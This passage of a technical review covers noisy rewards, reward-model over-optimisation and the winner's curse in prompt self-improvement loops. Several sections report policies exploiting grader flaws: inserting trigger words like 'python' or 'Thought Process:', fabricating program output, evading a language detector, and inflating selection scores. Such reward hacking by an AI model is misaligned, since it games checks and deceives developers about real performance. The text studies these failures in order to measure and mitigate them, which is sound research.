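| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

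Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. A grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did much less harm than one that a single word could cause to accept a wrong answer.

Suppose, for example, that a policy answers 20% of questions correctly, and 5% of its outputs contain a word that earns the reward whether or not the answer is right. The false-positive rate is 5%, so $J$ is 0.95 and the grader looks nearly perfect. The average reward is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. Every output with the word therefore has an advantage of +0.76, while the other outputs average −0.04.

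The word does raise the reward, and more trials only make that clearer. As the word spreads, the false-positive rate rises. Once 90% of outputs contain the word, $J$ has fallen to 0.1 and the average reward is 0.92. With four attempts per question, as in these experiments, all four would be rewarded in about 72% of groups, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

This explains why learning stops early, but not why "python" destroyed the models' ability to do sums. Egashira and colleagues found that the models learned a whole style of answering along with the trigger word. After "Certainly", the model usually worked through the sum as before, but with "python" it wrote a short program and made up the program's output.

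To measure this difference, the researchers took the outputs that contained a trigger and averaged the advantages that a perfect grader would have given them. The result, which they call the conditional advantage, is positive if those outputs are right more often than average. They then made 51 different three-word phrases into triggers, with one training run for each:

- **Common phrases in good answers** led to a plateau. "To the result" appeared in 12% of outputs, and accuracy ended at 68%.
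- **Common phrases in bad answers** led to collapse. With "reason step by", the model learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering, and accuracy ended at 2%.
- **Rarer phrases in bad answers** tended to die out before the model could exploit them. With "let me verify", accuracy reached 89%.

Rarer phrases in good answers could still spread along with the good answers and cause a plateau.

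The same faulty grader can therefore ruin one policy without harming another. A third model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote the word "python", so that trigger had no effect on it.

Error rates measured before training are a poor guide to how models will turn out. When the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up worse. In another test, the grader rejected every answer it identified as English. At first it rejected nearly all right answers, so $J$ was close to zero, yet both models recovered. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by repeating English words.

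Adding randomness to a trigger can make it less dangerous. When "python" earned the false reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. A wrong answer containing the word earned 0.5 on average, while a right answer earned 1, so solving the sum was the better strategy.

Real graders have triggers too. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run judged by a language model, where 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In another experiment, five of ten runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

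### Why repetition can't expose a fixed mistake

Grading an output again works well against random errors. In the earlier example, the grader rewarded 100 right outputs and 198 wrong ones. If it graded all 298 again and its errors were independent of the first round, all 100 right outputs but only about four wrong ones would pass, raising the share of right outputs from 34% to 96%. But if something about those 198 wrong outputs always made the grader accept them, the share would stay at 34% however often it repeated the check.

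Gupta and Joshi, for example, describe a checker for mathematics answers that accepts a whole number that is off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. If the correct answer is 12,345, it accepts 12,346 every time.

Running the policy more times doesn't correct the checker's mistakes either. Suppose that, on problems with large answers, a policy is right on 30% of trials and off by one on another 10%. The checker accepts both, so the measured success rate is 40%. Increasing the number of trials from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error from 4.9 percentage points to 0.5, but the measured rate is still ten points too high. If an update raised the share of off-by-one answers from 10% to 15%, repeated trials would show a five-point improvement even though the policy got no more answers right.

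A different grader can expose the mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Adding more graders may therefore provide less protection than expected. According to Gupta and Joshi, the errors of nine leading language models overlapped so much that their verdicts were worth about two independent votes.

Egashira and colleagues tested how much correct grading it takes to repair the damage by using the perfect grader for some updates and the faulty one for the rest. Using the perfect grader for one update in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. They had to use it for every second update to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases the trigger still spread to nearly every output, but the models learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty grader then rewarded everything, so almost all the remaining learning came from the perfect one.

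## What does a learned reward model add, and how does it fail?

A learner with only a noisy grader can still compare each reward with the rewards similar outputs received before. It fits a model to its past rewards and trains the policy on the model's predictions instead of the rewards. A single lucky reward then changes the policy much less. But the model can also obscure a real improvement, and it adds errors of its own.

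### What pooling removes

Suppose a coding agent has submitted 100 patches that stop a crash by deleting the line that crashes. All of them were wrong, but the grader passed two by mistake. Now the grader passes a 101st patch of the same kind. A reward model that treats the 101 patches as alike predicts their average reward, 3/101, so the policy trains on a reward of about 0.03 instead of 1. The variance of this average is about a hundredth of the variance of a single reward.

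But perhaps this particular line served no purpose, and the latest patch was a real fix. The model still predicts 0.03. If the agent kept submitting such fixes and the grader passed every one, the prediction would reach 0.5 only after 96 of them (98 passes in 196 patches). So little reward would barely train the policy to submit them. A more flexible model might group these patches separately because the line was unused. It would then have fewer past cases to average, so luck would affect its predictions more.

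A simple comparison shows when pooling is worth it. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single reward around the true average for its case, and $\tau^2$ the variance of those true averages among the cases that the model treats as alike. The average of $n$ trials of one case has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. A prediction pooled from a very large number of similar cases has an expected squared error of $\tau^2$. The model is therefore more accurate when

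$$n < \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

If an agent fixes a group of similar bugs 30% of the time on average, and the bugs' success rates have a standard deviation of 0.1, then $\sigma^2$ is 0.20 and $\tau^2$ is 0.01, and the model is more accurate than averaging a bug's trials until the bug has had 20 of them. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the average of just two trials is more accurate than the model. So a reward model helps most when reward samples are few and cases resemble one another.

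*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a different kind of agent. This agent first explores without any reward and learns $d$ features of each situation that summarise how to reach it. When someone later specifies a task by giving rewards, the agent needs only $d$ numbers to choose a policy. Each number is the average, over many situations, of the reward times one feature. The agent can compute these averages directly from the $N$ rewards it has seen, or it can fit a reward model $\hat r$ to those rewards and use its predictions to compute the averages over all the situations it has stored.

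Both options share an error from imperfect features. Beyond that, the reward model's policy falls short of the best possible return by at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\,\big|r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)\big|$$

With direct averaging, the extra shortfall is at most the following, with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\zeta\,d}{N\delta}\,\big(v + \mathrm{Var}(r)\big)}$$

Here $v$ is the largest noise variance of a single reward, $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is how much the true reward varies between situations, and $\zeta$ measures how sharply the features can peak. Halving this bound takes four times as many rewards. The bound stays above zero even when the rewards have no noise, because chance still determines which situations the agent samples.

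Touati and Ollivier recommend a reward model when the agent knows its environment well but has seen few rewards, because direct averaging would treat every situation without a sampled reward as having zero reward. If the agent also has little experience of its environment, they suggest using fewer features, which smooths the reward without a separate model.

A reward model helps only if it adds something that direct averaging lacks. A linear model built on the same features has been shown to give the same answer as direct averaging if both use the same distribution of situations. The guarantee for the reward model also depends on its largest error in any situation. That error is hard to check, and policies tend to find such errors, for reasons explained later in this section.

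### Training on predicted rewards

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) tested the basic method in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added a network that predicts the reward at each step and trained it on the noisy rewards by minimising the squared error. The learner used these predictions in place of the observed rewards. If the model averages $N$ rewards from the same situation, the variance of the reward falls to $1/N$ of its original value.

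In one experiment, they added random noise to the reward at every step of several Atari games. They compared their method with a standard learner and with a version of that learner that also practised predicting rewards but didn't train on the predictions. These are the average scores in Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Better of the two comparison learners | Trained on predicted rewards |
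|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 | 271 |
| 0.1 | 223 | 257 |
| 0.2 | 119 | 239 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 222 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 210 |

Breakout was one of the clearest successes, but in Pong every method failed at the highest noise level. Without noise, the reward model lowered performance by about 9% on average across the Atari games and about 8% across four simulated robots, because it had no noise to remove and its own errors remained.

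On the simulated robots, Romoff and colleagues also made rewards sparse by randomly replacing them with zero. The reward model made almost no difference on average when 60% to 80% of the rewards were missing. It clearly helped when 90% or more were missing, though even at 90% two of the four robots did worse with it. Romoff and colleagues suspect that a network trained mostly on zeros has trouble learning the nonzero rewards, which is the same risk as in the deleted-line example.

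The method requires no knowledge of the noise, but it assumes that the average noisy reward still favours the right behaviour. If it doesn't, a better estimate of the average won't help. The random grading errors in the previous section meet the assumption as long as $J$ is positive and the learner subtracts a baseline.

### Correcting the average

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, deal with misleading averages. They use a table of error rates that lists how often each true reward turns into each observed one. For rewards of 0 and 1, the corrected reward is

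$$\hat r = \frac{r - f_+}{J}$$

where $f_+$ is the false-positive rate. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, $J$ is 0.7, so an observed 1 becomes 1.29 and an observed 0 becomes −0.14. A right output then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as they should.

The correction removes bias but increases variance. Dividing by 0.7 roughly doubles the variance of the rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples a learner needs grows by at most a factor of about $1/J^2$, which is about 2 when $J$ is 0.7, as here, and 25 when $J$ is 0.2.

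They tested it on CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, for at most 200 steps. If more than half of these rewards flip to −1, the average reward per step is negative, and the agent does best by dropping the pole at once. With heavy noise, a standard learner scored 17 out of 200, and the same learner with corrected rewards scored 186. They also averaged the noisy rewards without correcting them, following Romoff and colleagues, but these agents generally didn't learn the best policy. Averaging the corrected rewards often worked better than correction alone, because averaging reduces the variance that the correction adds.

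That learner knew the true error rates. When they are unknown, the method estimates them by collecting repeated rewards for the same situation and action, taking the most common one as the truth, and counting how often the others appear. On five Atari games, where hardly any screen appears twice, the method treated neighbouring frames as the same situation. The average score was 84.6% higher than when learning from uncorrected rewards with 10% noise, and 80.8% higher with 30% noise.

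Some failures don't show in the averages. At 30% noise, for example, the score in Seaquest fell from 409 to 262. At 10% noise, using the estimated error rates gave a higher average score than using the true ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the correction may encourage exploration, but the difference could also be chance variation between training runs.

More fundamentally, the estimate works only if the true reward for a given situation and action is always the same. If the environment sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes 0 for the same action in the same situation, the method can't distinguish that luck from grading errors. A learner therefore has to know that the true reward doesn't vary before it can use this method to measure grading errors.

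### Predicting the whole distribution

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) combines a learned network with a correction for misleading averages. The method divides the range of rewards into intervals and trains a network to predict how often the observed reward falls into each one. The learner then shifts each observed reward to the most probable interval.

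Errors in reported rewards can distort the average without changing the most common value. Suppose action A always earns 2, but a faulty sensor reports −8 in 40% of cases. The average report is −2, which makes A look worse than an action B that always earns 1, but the most common report is still the correct value of 2.

The basic version must be given the number of intervals and the range of rewards. A more general version trains several networks with different numbers of intervals and compares their prediction errors. Adding intervals raises the error until their number matches the structure of the noise, and then the error levels off. The method locates this point by a vote across the networks. It sets the range using the 1st and 99th percentiles of recent rewards, so that a few extreme values don't distort it.

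The two versions matched or came within 5% of the best result in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. But the noise in these settings had exactly the form the method assumes. With other kinds of noise, the method performed about as well as earlier ones.

The approach also depends on the true reward being the most common one. A lottery ticket that pays 100 one time in a hundred is worth 1 on average, but its most common payoff is 0. Unless the next situation reveals the win, the network would treat the prize as an error. A breakthrough that earns far more than anything before it is also, at first, the kind of extreme value the percentile rule is meant to ignore.

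### Corrections for group sampling

Correcting the rewards in this way has little effect on a learner that subtracts a group average. Subtracting the average cancels $f_+$, and dividing by $J$ only changes the step size. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the correction has scaled by the same factor, so the corrected rewards give exactly the same advantages as the original ones.

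El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, nevertheless find a reason to correct for noise. As in Rad and colleagues' analysis, the reason is the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which noise doesn't weaken. They derive an equation for the success rate $p$ at which training on a single question settles:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma}\right)$$

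where $p_0$ is the starting success rate, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards at the final success rate.

With a strong penalty of $\beta = 2$, a policy that starts at a 30% success rate settles at 54% if the grader is perfect, but at 47% if the grader has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. With a penalty of 0.1, the success rate approaches 100% in both cases. So by this equation, noise noticeably lowers the final success rate only when the penalty is strong. The equation assumes that the policy can adapt perfectly to each question, which a real network can't do.

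The method estimates how often the grader marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, then uses these rates to remove the bias from the updates. Estimating the rates normally requires answers whose correctness is already known. With existing reward models as graders, the largest accuracy gains from the correction were 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming. In some tests with artificial noise, the corrected learner beat one trained on perfect rewards, so part of the benefit may come from something other than removing errors.

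The method assumes that the grader's errors on a given question depend only on whether the answer is right, so it can't correct a grader that accepts any answer containing a particular word.

### Why model errors grow during training

A reward model that overrates a certain kind of answer makes a systematic error, as the graders with trigger words did in the previous section. Unlike luck, this error grows as training makes those answers more common, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

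Suppose 90% of a policy's answers are ordinary, with a true quality of 0.5, and 9% are good, with a quality of 0.8. The reward model scores both correctly. The other 1% are worthless, but the model gives them a perfect score of 1. Training with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy ideally leads to

$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{k \times \text{score}}$$

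where a larger $k$ means a weaker penalty, so the policy moves further towards high scores:

| $k$ | Share of worthless answers | Average score from the model | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 67% | 0.92 | 0.26 |

The model's score rises throughout, while the true quality rises slightly and then collapses. At the start, the model's average was off by only 0.01. If it had instead overrated a new random 1% of answers each time, no kind of answer would have had a lasting advantage, and the error would have stayed about that small.

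Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. As they optimised policies against these other models, the policies' scores from those models kept rising, but their scores from the first model rose and then fell.

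More recent experiments show the same thing. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that when they trained on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner than when they trained on it directly, and could fall if training continued. The small judge model in the previous section is another example. Developers often limit this problem by training on each prompt only a few times.

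How bad this gets also depends on whether the reward model keeps learning. Romoff and colleagues trained their model on new rewards throughout. If it overrated some behaviour, the policy would try that behaviour more often, and the poor rewards that followed would correct the model. A model trained once on people's preferences gets no such correction, and it has to judge answers that look less and less like the ones it learned from.

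### Why accuracy is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks the better of two answers higher. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate model can make learning arbitrarily slow. If the model scores three answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, the ranking may be right, but every advantage is close to zero.

What also matters is the reward variance, which here means how widely the model's scores differ across the answers that the current policy is likely to give. This variance is useful, unlike the variance that comes from luck, because it tells the policy which answers to prefer. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

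$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times as long. Before comparing models in their experiments, they put all the scores on a common scale, so that a model couldn't gain an advantage by multiplying its scores by a constant.

They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, with an established reward model standing in for the true reward. They also made an artificial model that ranked every answer perfectly but squeezed the scores together. Three of the models had these properties:

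| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own answers | 0.63 | 66% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% |
| Perfect ranking, scores squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% |

The perfect ranker improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, using one learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training directly on the true reward. After one pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. The negative correlation is due in large part to the artificial model, and a comparison of so few reward models can't show how accuracy and improvement are related in general.

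Accuracy still affects how much training improves the true reward. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise as much. The best reward model also differed between language models, because scores that separate one policy's likely answers may hardly separate another's. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy therefore can't show which one is best for a given policy.

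### When a wrong score helps

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some reward errors speed up real improvement. As an earlier section showed, policy gradients can favour a common mediocre action over a rarer, better one, because an action's effect on the policy is its probability times its advantage.

Suppose an excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. An answer's pull on the policy is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018 for the excellent answer and 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162 for the mediocre one, about 90 times as strong. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre answer, and then takes a long time to leave it because its updates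 shrink as it approaches certainty.

If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer has a positive advantage, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time when the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof covers a simple policy that receives exact average updates, so the delay is not due to luck.

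They also identify errors that usually do little harm. An answer that scores below the policy's average loses probability anyway, so its exact score hardly matters. An error on a very improbable answer has little effect at first, but the initial probability low enough to guarantee this shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The 1% of worthless answers in the earlier example shows how a rare error can take over if training goes on long enough.

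The same reasoning applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. Some runs gave half a point for each instruction, and others gave one point only for following both. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the instructions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit worked, so a developer can't choose a reward from the starting success rates alone.

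They then tried to predict which reward models would train a policy well. Their measure resembles ordinary accuracy, but it ignores a wrong ranking if every worse answer still scores below the policy's average. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted real gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer therefore still has to run the training and check the policy with a trusted grader to find out whether a reward model works.

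### Using uncertainty to flag suspect scores

A reward model could at least indicate when its reward estimates are uncertain. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) developed an early method for this using Atari games. Their learner had no access to the game's score. It was trained on 12 recorded games by mediocre players, with labels for which of any two games was better.

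The method first trains a network to predict these preferences, then freezes everything except the last layer, which combines 65 features into a reward. It draws 100,000 settings of that layer, favouring those that fit the preferences well. Each setting is a different guess about the true reward. Because the features stay fixed, drawing them all takes about five minutes on a laptop.

To evaluate a policy, the method calculates its return under every guess. The mean is the best single prediction, and the 5th percentile is a pessimistic one, which only 5% of the guesses fall below. These are some of the results for Breakout. The predictions are not in game points, so only their order matters:

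| Policy | Mean prediction | 5th percentile | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely trained | 0.8 | −1.7 | 2.2 |
| Partly trained | 21.5 | 11.6 | 43.8 |
| Trained on the mean of the guesses | 88 | 25 | 393 |
| Trained on the most probable guess | 2,030 | 76 | 420 |
| Never releases the ball | 6,256 | −135 | 0 |

The last policy does nothing for almost 100,000 steps, until the game times out. Many of the guesses give a small reward for every step survived, because longer games in the recordings also tended to have higher scores. Doing nothing therefore has by far the highest mean prediction of any policy. But the recordings contain nothing like it, so the guesses disagree widely about what it is worth, and its 5th percentile is the lowest of all the policies.

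The method was less reliable in some of the other games. Brown and Niekum suspect that the features fitted the 12 recordings too closely. All the guesses share those features, so if the features leave out something important, the guesses can agree and still be wrong. The overlapping errors of the nine language models in the previous section suggest that using several separate models has a similar problem.

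The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a policy trains against the pessimistic score, because the researchers wrote the do-nothing policy themselves to test the method. A policy trained to raise the 5th percentile would move towards behaviour for which nearly all the guesses are too high, and measuring disagreement between the guesses would not reveal the error.

Uncertainty also can't distinguish a real improvement from an error. A new strategy that works may differ from the recordings as much as doing nothing does, and the guesses about it may vary just as widely. A pessimistic learner would then reject both. A developer can use the spread of the guesses to choose which scores to check, but checking them requires rewards from a grader that doesn't share the model's errors.

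## What happens when a search keeps whatever scored best?

When a search tests many changes and keeps the one that scored highest, that score can be misleading even if the grader makes no mistakes. Developers use this kind of search to find better instructions for a language model, the best saved version of a policy, and better training methods.

Keeping whatever scored best is riskier than making many small updates, because the search accepts or rejects a whole change based on one noisy comparison. With small updates, lucky and unlucky returns tend to cancel out. A keep-if-better search adopts a bad change in full if its test was lucky and discards a good one if its test was unlucky, so the changes it keeps are mostly ones whose scores were too high.

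Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, and the test comparing it with the current version has a standard error of 5.6 points. The change still scores higher than the current version, and so passes, 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured gain averages 2.9 points. If the search tests four such changes with independent errors, there is a 50% chance that at least one passes. With 16 times as many test items, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and such a change almost never passes.

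### The winner's curse

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much the best of several candidates overstates its own quality. Suppose a search tests $K$ candidates on the same $n$ items and compares each with the current version. The measured gain of candidate $k$ is

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the true gain, $c$ is an error that all the candidates share because they are scored on the same items against the same current version, and $\eta_k$ is the error specific to candidate $k$. On fresh items, both errors average to zero for any one candidate.

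If the candidates are equally good, the search simply picks the one with the largest $\eta_k$. The largest of several random errors is usually positive, so the winner looks better than it is. For normally distributed errors with a variance of $v$ per item, the average overstatement is

$$\kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one candidate, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen.

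With four candidates and a variance of 0.05, the winner's score is too high by about 1.03 × √(0.05/16) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 points, on 16 items and by about 1.4 points on 256. Testing 16 candidates instead of four on the 16 items would raise this error only from 5.8 to 9.9 points.

If the candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of their true gains and $e = \sqrt{v/n}$ the standard deviation of their own errors. The overstatement is then

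$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

If $s$ and $e$ are both 5.6 points, the highest-scoring of four candidates leads the average candidate by about 8 points on the test. Half of that lead is luck, so the winner's score is about 4 points too high. Choosing it is still sensible, because it is about 4 points better than the average candidate.

### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested this over many rounds. In their main experiments, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters solved tasks by following a written instruction, which began as a single sentence. In each of 20 rounds, the model was given the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The search scored these on the same small set of selection items every round and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction.

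The tasks were TREC (sorting questions by the type of answer they need), Banking77 (sorting messages from bank customers) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The researchers also scored instructions on 600 items that the loop never used.

In some runs, every candidate was scored on the held-out items. The first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were better than the instruction they were meant to replace, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. This makes it hard to rely on a noisy test, because most of the candidates that could pass by luck are harmful.

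For the main study they fixed the hypotheses and the design before the first run. They ran each set-up with eight random seeds and took the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so that a larger selection set would improve only the scoring. The table shows the results of the keep-if-better rule in percentage points:

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Final score too high by, 16 items | Final score too high by, 256 items |
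|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every row except Banking77 (p = 0.058). The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, but to no detectable improvement on GSM8K.

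These errors are larger than the 5.8 points in the worked example partly because luck accumulates over rounds. The current instruction's score on 16 items was about 8 points too high after the first few rounds and about 14 points too high after more than ten.

The problem also occurred with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. When it started from an already competent instruction, its scores on 16 selection items rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but its held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points on TREC and rose by 0.2 on Banking77.

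### The same problem in prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang also examined two published tools that improve instructions automatically. GEPA has a language model reflect on failures and rewrite the instruction, and it returns the version with the best score on a validation set. These are its gains in percentage points after scoring about 1,000 answers:

| Task | Validation items | Gain on the validation set | Held-out gain |
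|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The small validation set made the scores far too optimistic, but the instructions it produced were about as good as those from a larger set. Testing each version on a small set takes fewer scored answers, so GEPA can try more versions with the same total. In a longer run of 2,250 scored answers, it collected 91 versions with 16 validation items and nine with 256. Trying more versions apparently made up for the noise in choosing between them.

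The other tool, MIPROv2, chooses from a pool of instructions that it writes in advance, so a smaller validation set doesn't give it more to choose from. On TREC its held-out gain was 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16, and the gain was larger with 256 items for all five seeds. But the larger set also used sixteen times as many scored answers. On Banking77 with 16 items, MIPROv2 returned instructions that were 1.6 points worse than the original, although their validation scores were 5 points better.

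The winner's curse formula predicted how GEPA's overstatement changed with the size of the validation set, but large overstatements were up to 1.9 times the predicted size. A likely reason is that GEPA builds new versions from ones that already scored well on the same items, while the formula assumes fresh items.

These tools and loops change a model's instructions, not its weights. The formula also applies to saved policies or training settings, because it depends only on the number of candidates and the noise in their scores. The share of harmful changes can't be assumed to be the same, since a gradient step computed from many trials may be more likely to help than a rewrite. The noise may also be larger in reinforcement learning. Hu and Tang's models gave a single fixed answer to each item within a run, whereas an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If that raised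 the variance from 0.05 to 0.2, the top score among four equally good candidates would be 11.5 points too high on 16 items, instead of 5.8.

### A stricter test before each change

An obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, argues that keep-if-better loops amount to running hundreds of significance tests on one small dataset and believing every winner. He proposes a test that works like a series of bets:

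1. Run the current version and the candidate on the same items, and ignore items where both are right or both are wrong.
2. Start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 whenever only the candidate is right, and by 0.5 whenever only the current version is right.
3. Accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the items run out first, reject it.

If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets don't raise the stake on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks it. The tester can therefore stop early without the extra false positives that repeated checking usually brings.

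Shawn tested this on Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each round, a loop proposed one change to the instruction and scored it on the same 40 items. In one set of runs, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence, so removing it was known to be a large improvement. In the other set, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied from one attempt to the next.

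With the harmful sentence, keep-if-better accepted three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on separate test items. PACE accepted only the real improvement. With no large improvement available, keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 changes per run on GSM8K, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run, and accuracy stayed about the same.

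The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so PACE could still accept up to five of 100 worthless candidates on average. It also misses many modest improvements. Each win multiplies the stake by 1.5, so eight wins in a row are enough to pass the threshold of 20 (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), but each loss cancels almost two wins. Suppose only the candidate is right on 15% of items and only the current version is right on 5%, a real gain of 10 points. At its typical rate of growth, the stake would need about 115 items to reach 20, but the loop has only 40.

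### Do stricter tests improve the final result?

Hu and Tang compared keep-if-better with three stricter rules over whole runs. McNemar's test is a standard significance test that, like PACE, looks only at items where the two versions differ. Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. A Bayesian rule lowers each measured gain according to how often changes helped in earlier pilot runs. These are the held-out gains with 16 selection items:

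| Model and task | Keep-if-better | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

No stricter rule beat keep-if-better overall. McNemar's test did badly on TREC because it rejected most of the real improvements. A candidate needs at least five wins and no losses to pass it. The Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points behind keep-if-better on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead.

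But the stricter rules did help when the researchers tested single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average keep-if-better decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. The stricter rules avoided this loss, mainly by accepting fewer changes. So something about complete runs must make keep-if-better less harmful.

Hu and Tang suggest that a lucky score protects the current version from being replaced, an effect they call lock-in. Suppose the current instruction is right on 62.5% of all items but got 12 of the 16 selection items right (75%). A new candidate then has to get at least 13 right. If its true accuracy is 70% and its errors are independent, it has a 25% chance of doing so. If the current instruction had scored 10 out of 16, matching its true accuracy, the candidate would have needed only 11, and its chance would have been 66%. The inflated score therefore blocks some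 real improvements, but it blocks harmful changes even more often.

One small experiment supports this. When the loop drew new selection items each round, which removes the protection, it accepted twice as many changes as when it reused items, but its final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3. The evidence is weak because the experiment used a single set-up with three seeds, and the runs with new items also had fewer usable candidates.

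The two papers agree on the facts more than their conclusions suggest. Shawn mainly counts false changes, and PACE clearly makes fewer of them than keep-if-better. The results for final accuracy are less clear. In the runs with a harmful sentence, the two rules tied on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and keep-if-better gained 54, but Shawn says this difference is within the variation between seeds. When the harmful sentence was milder, keep-if-better gained more (18 points against 14).

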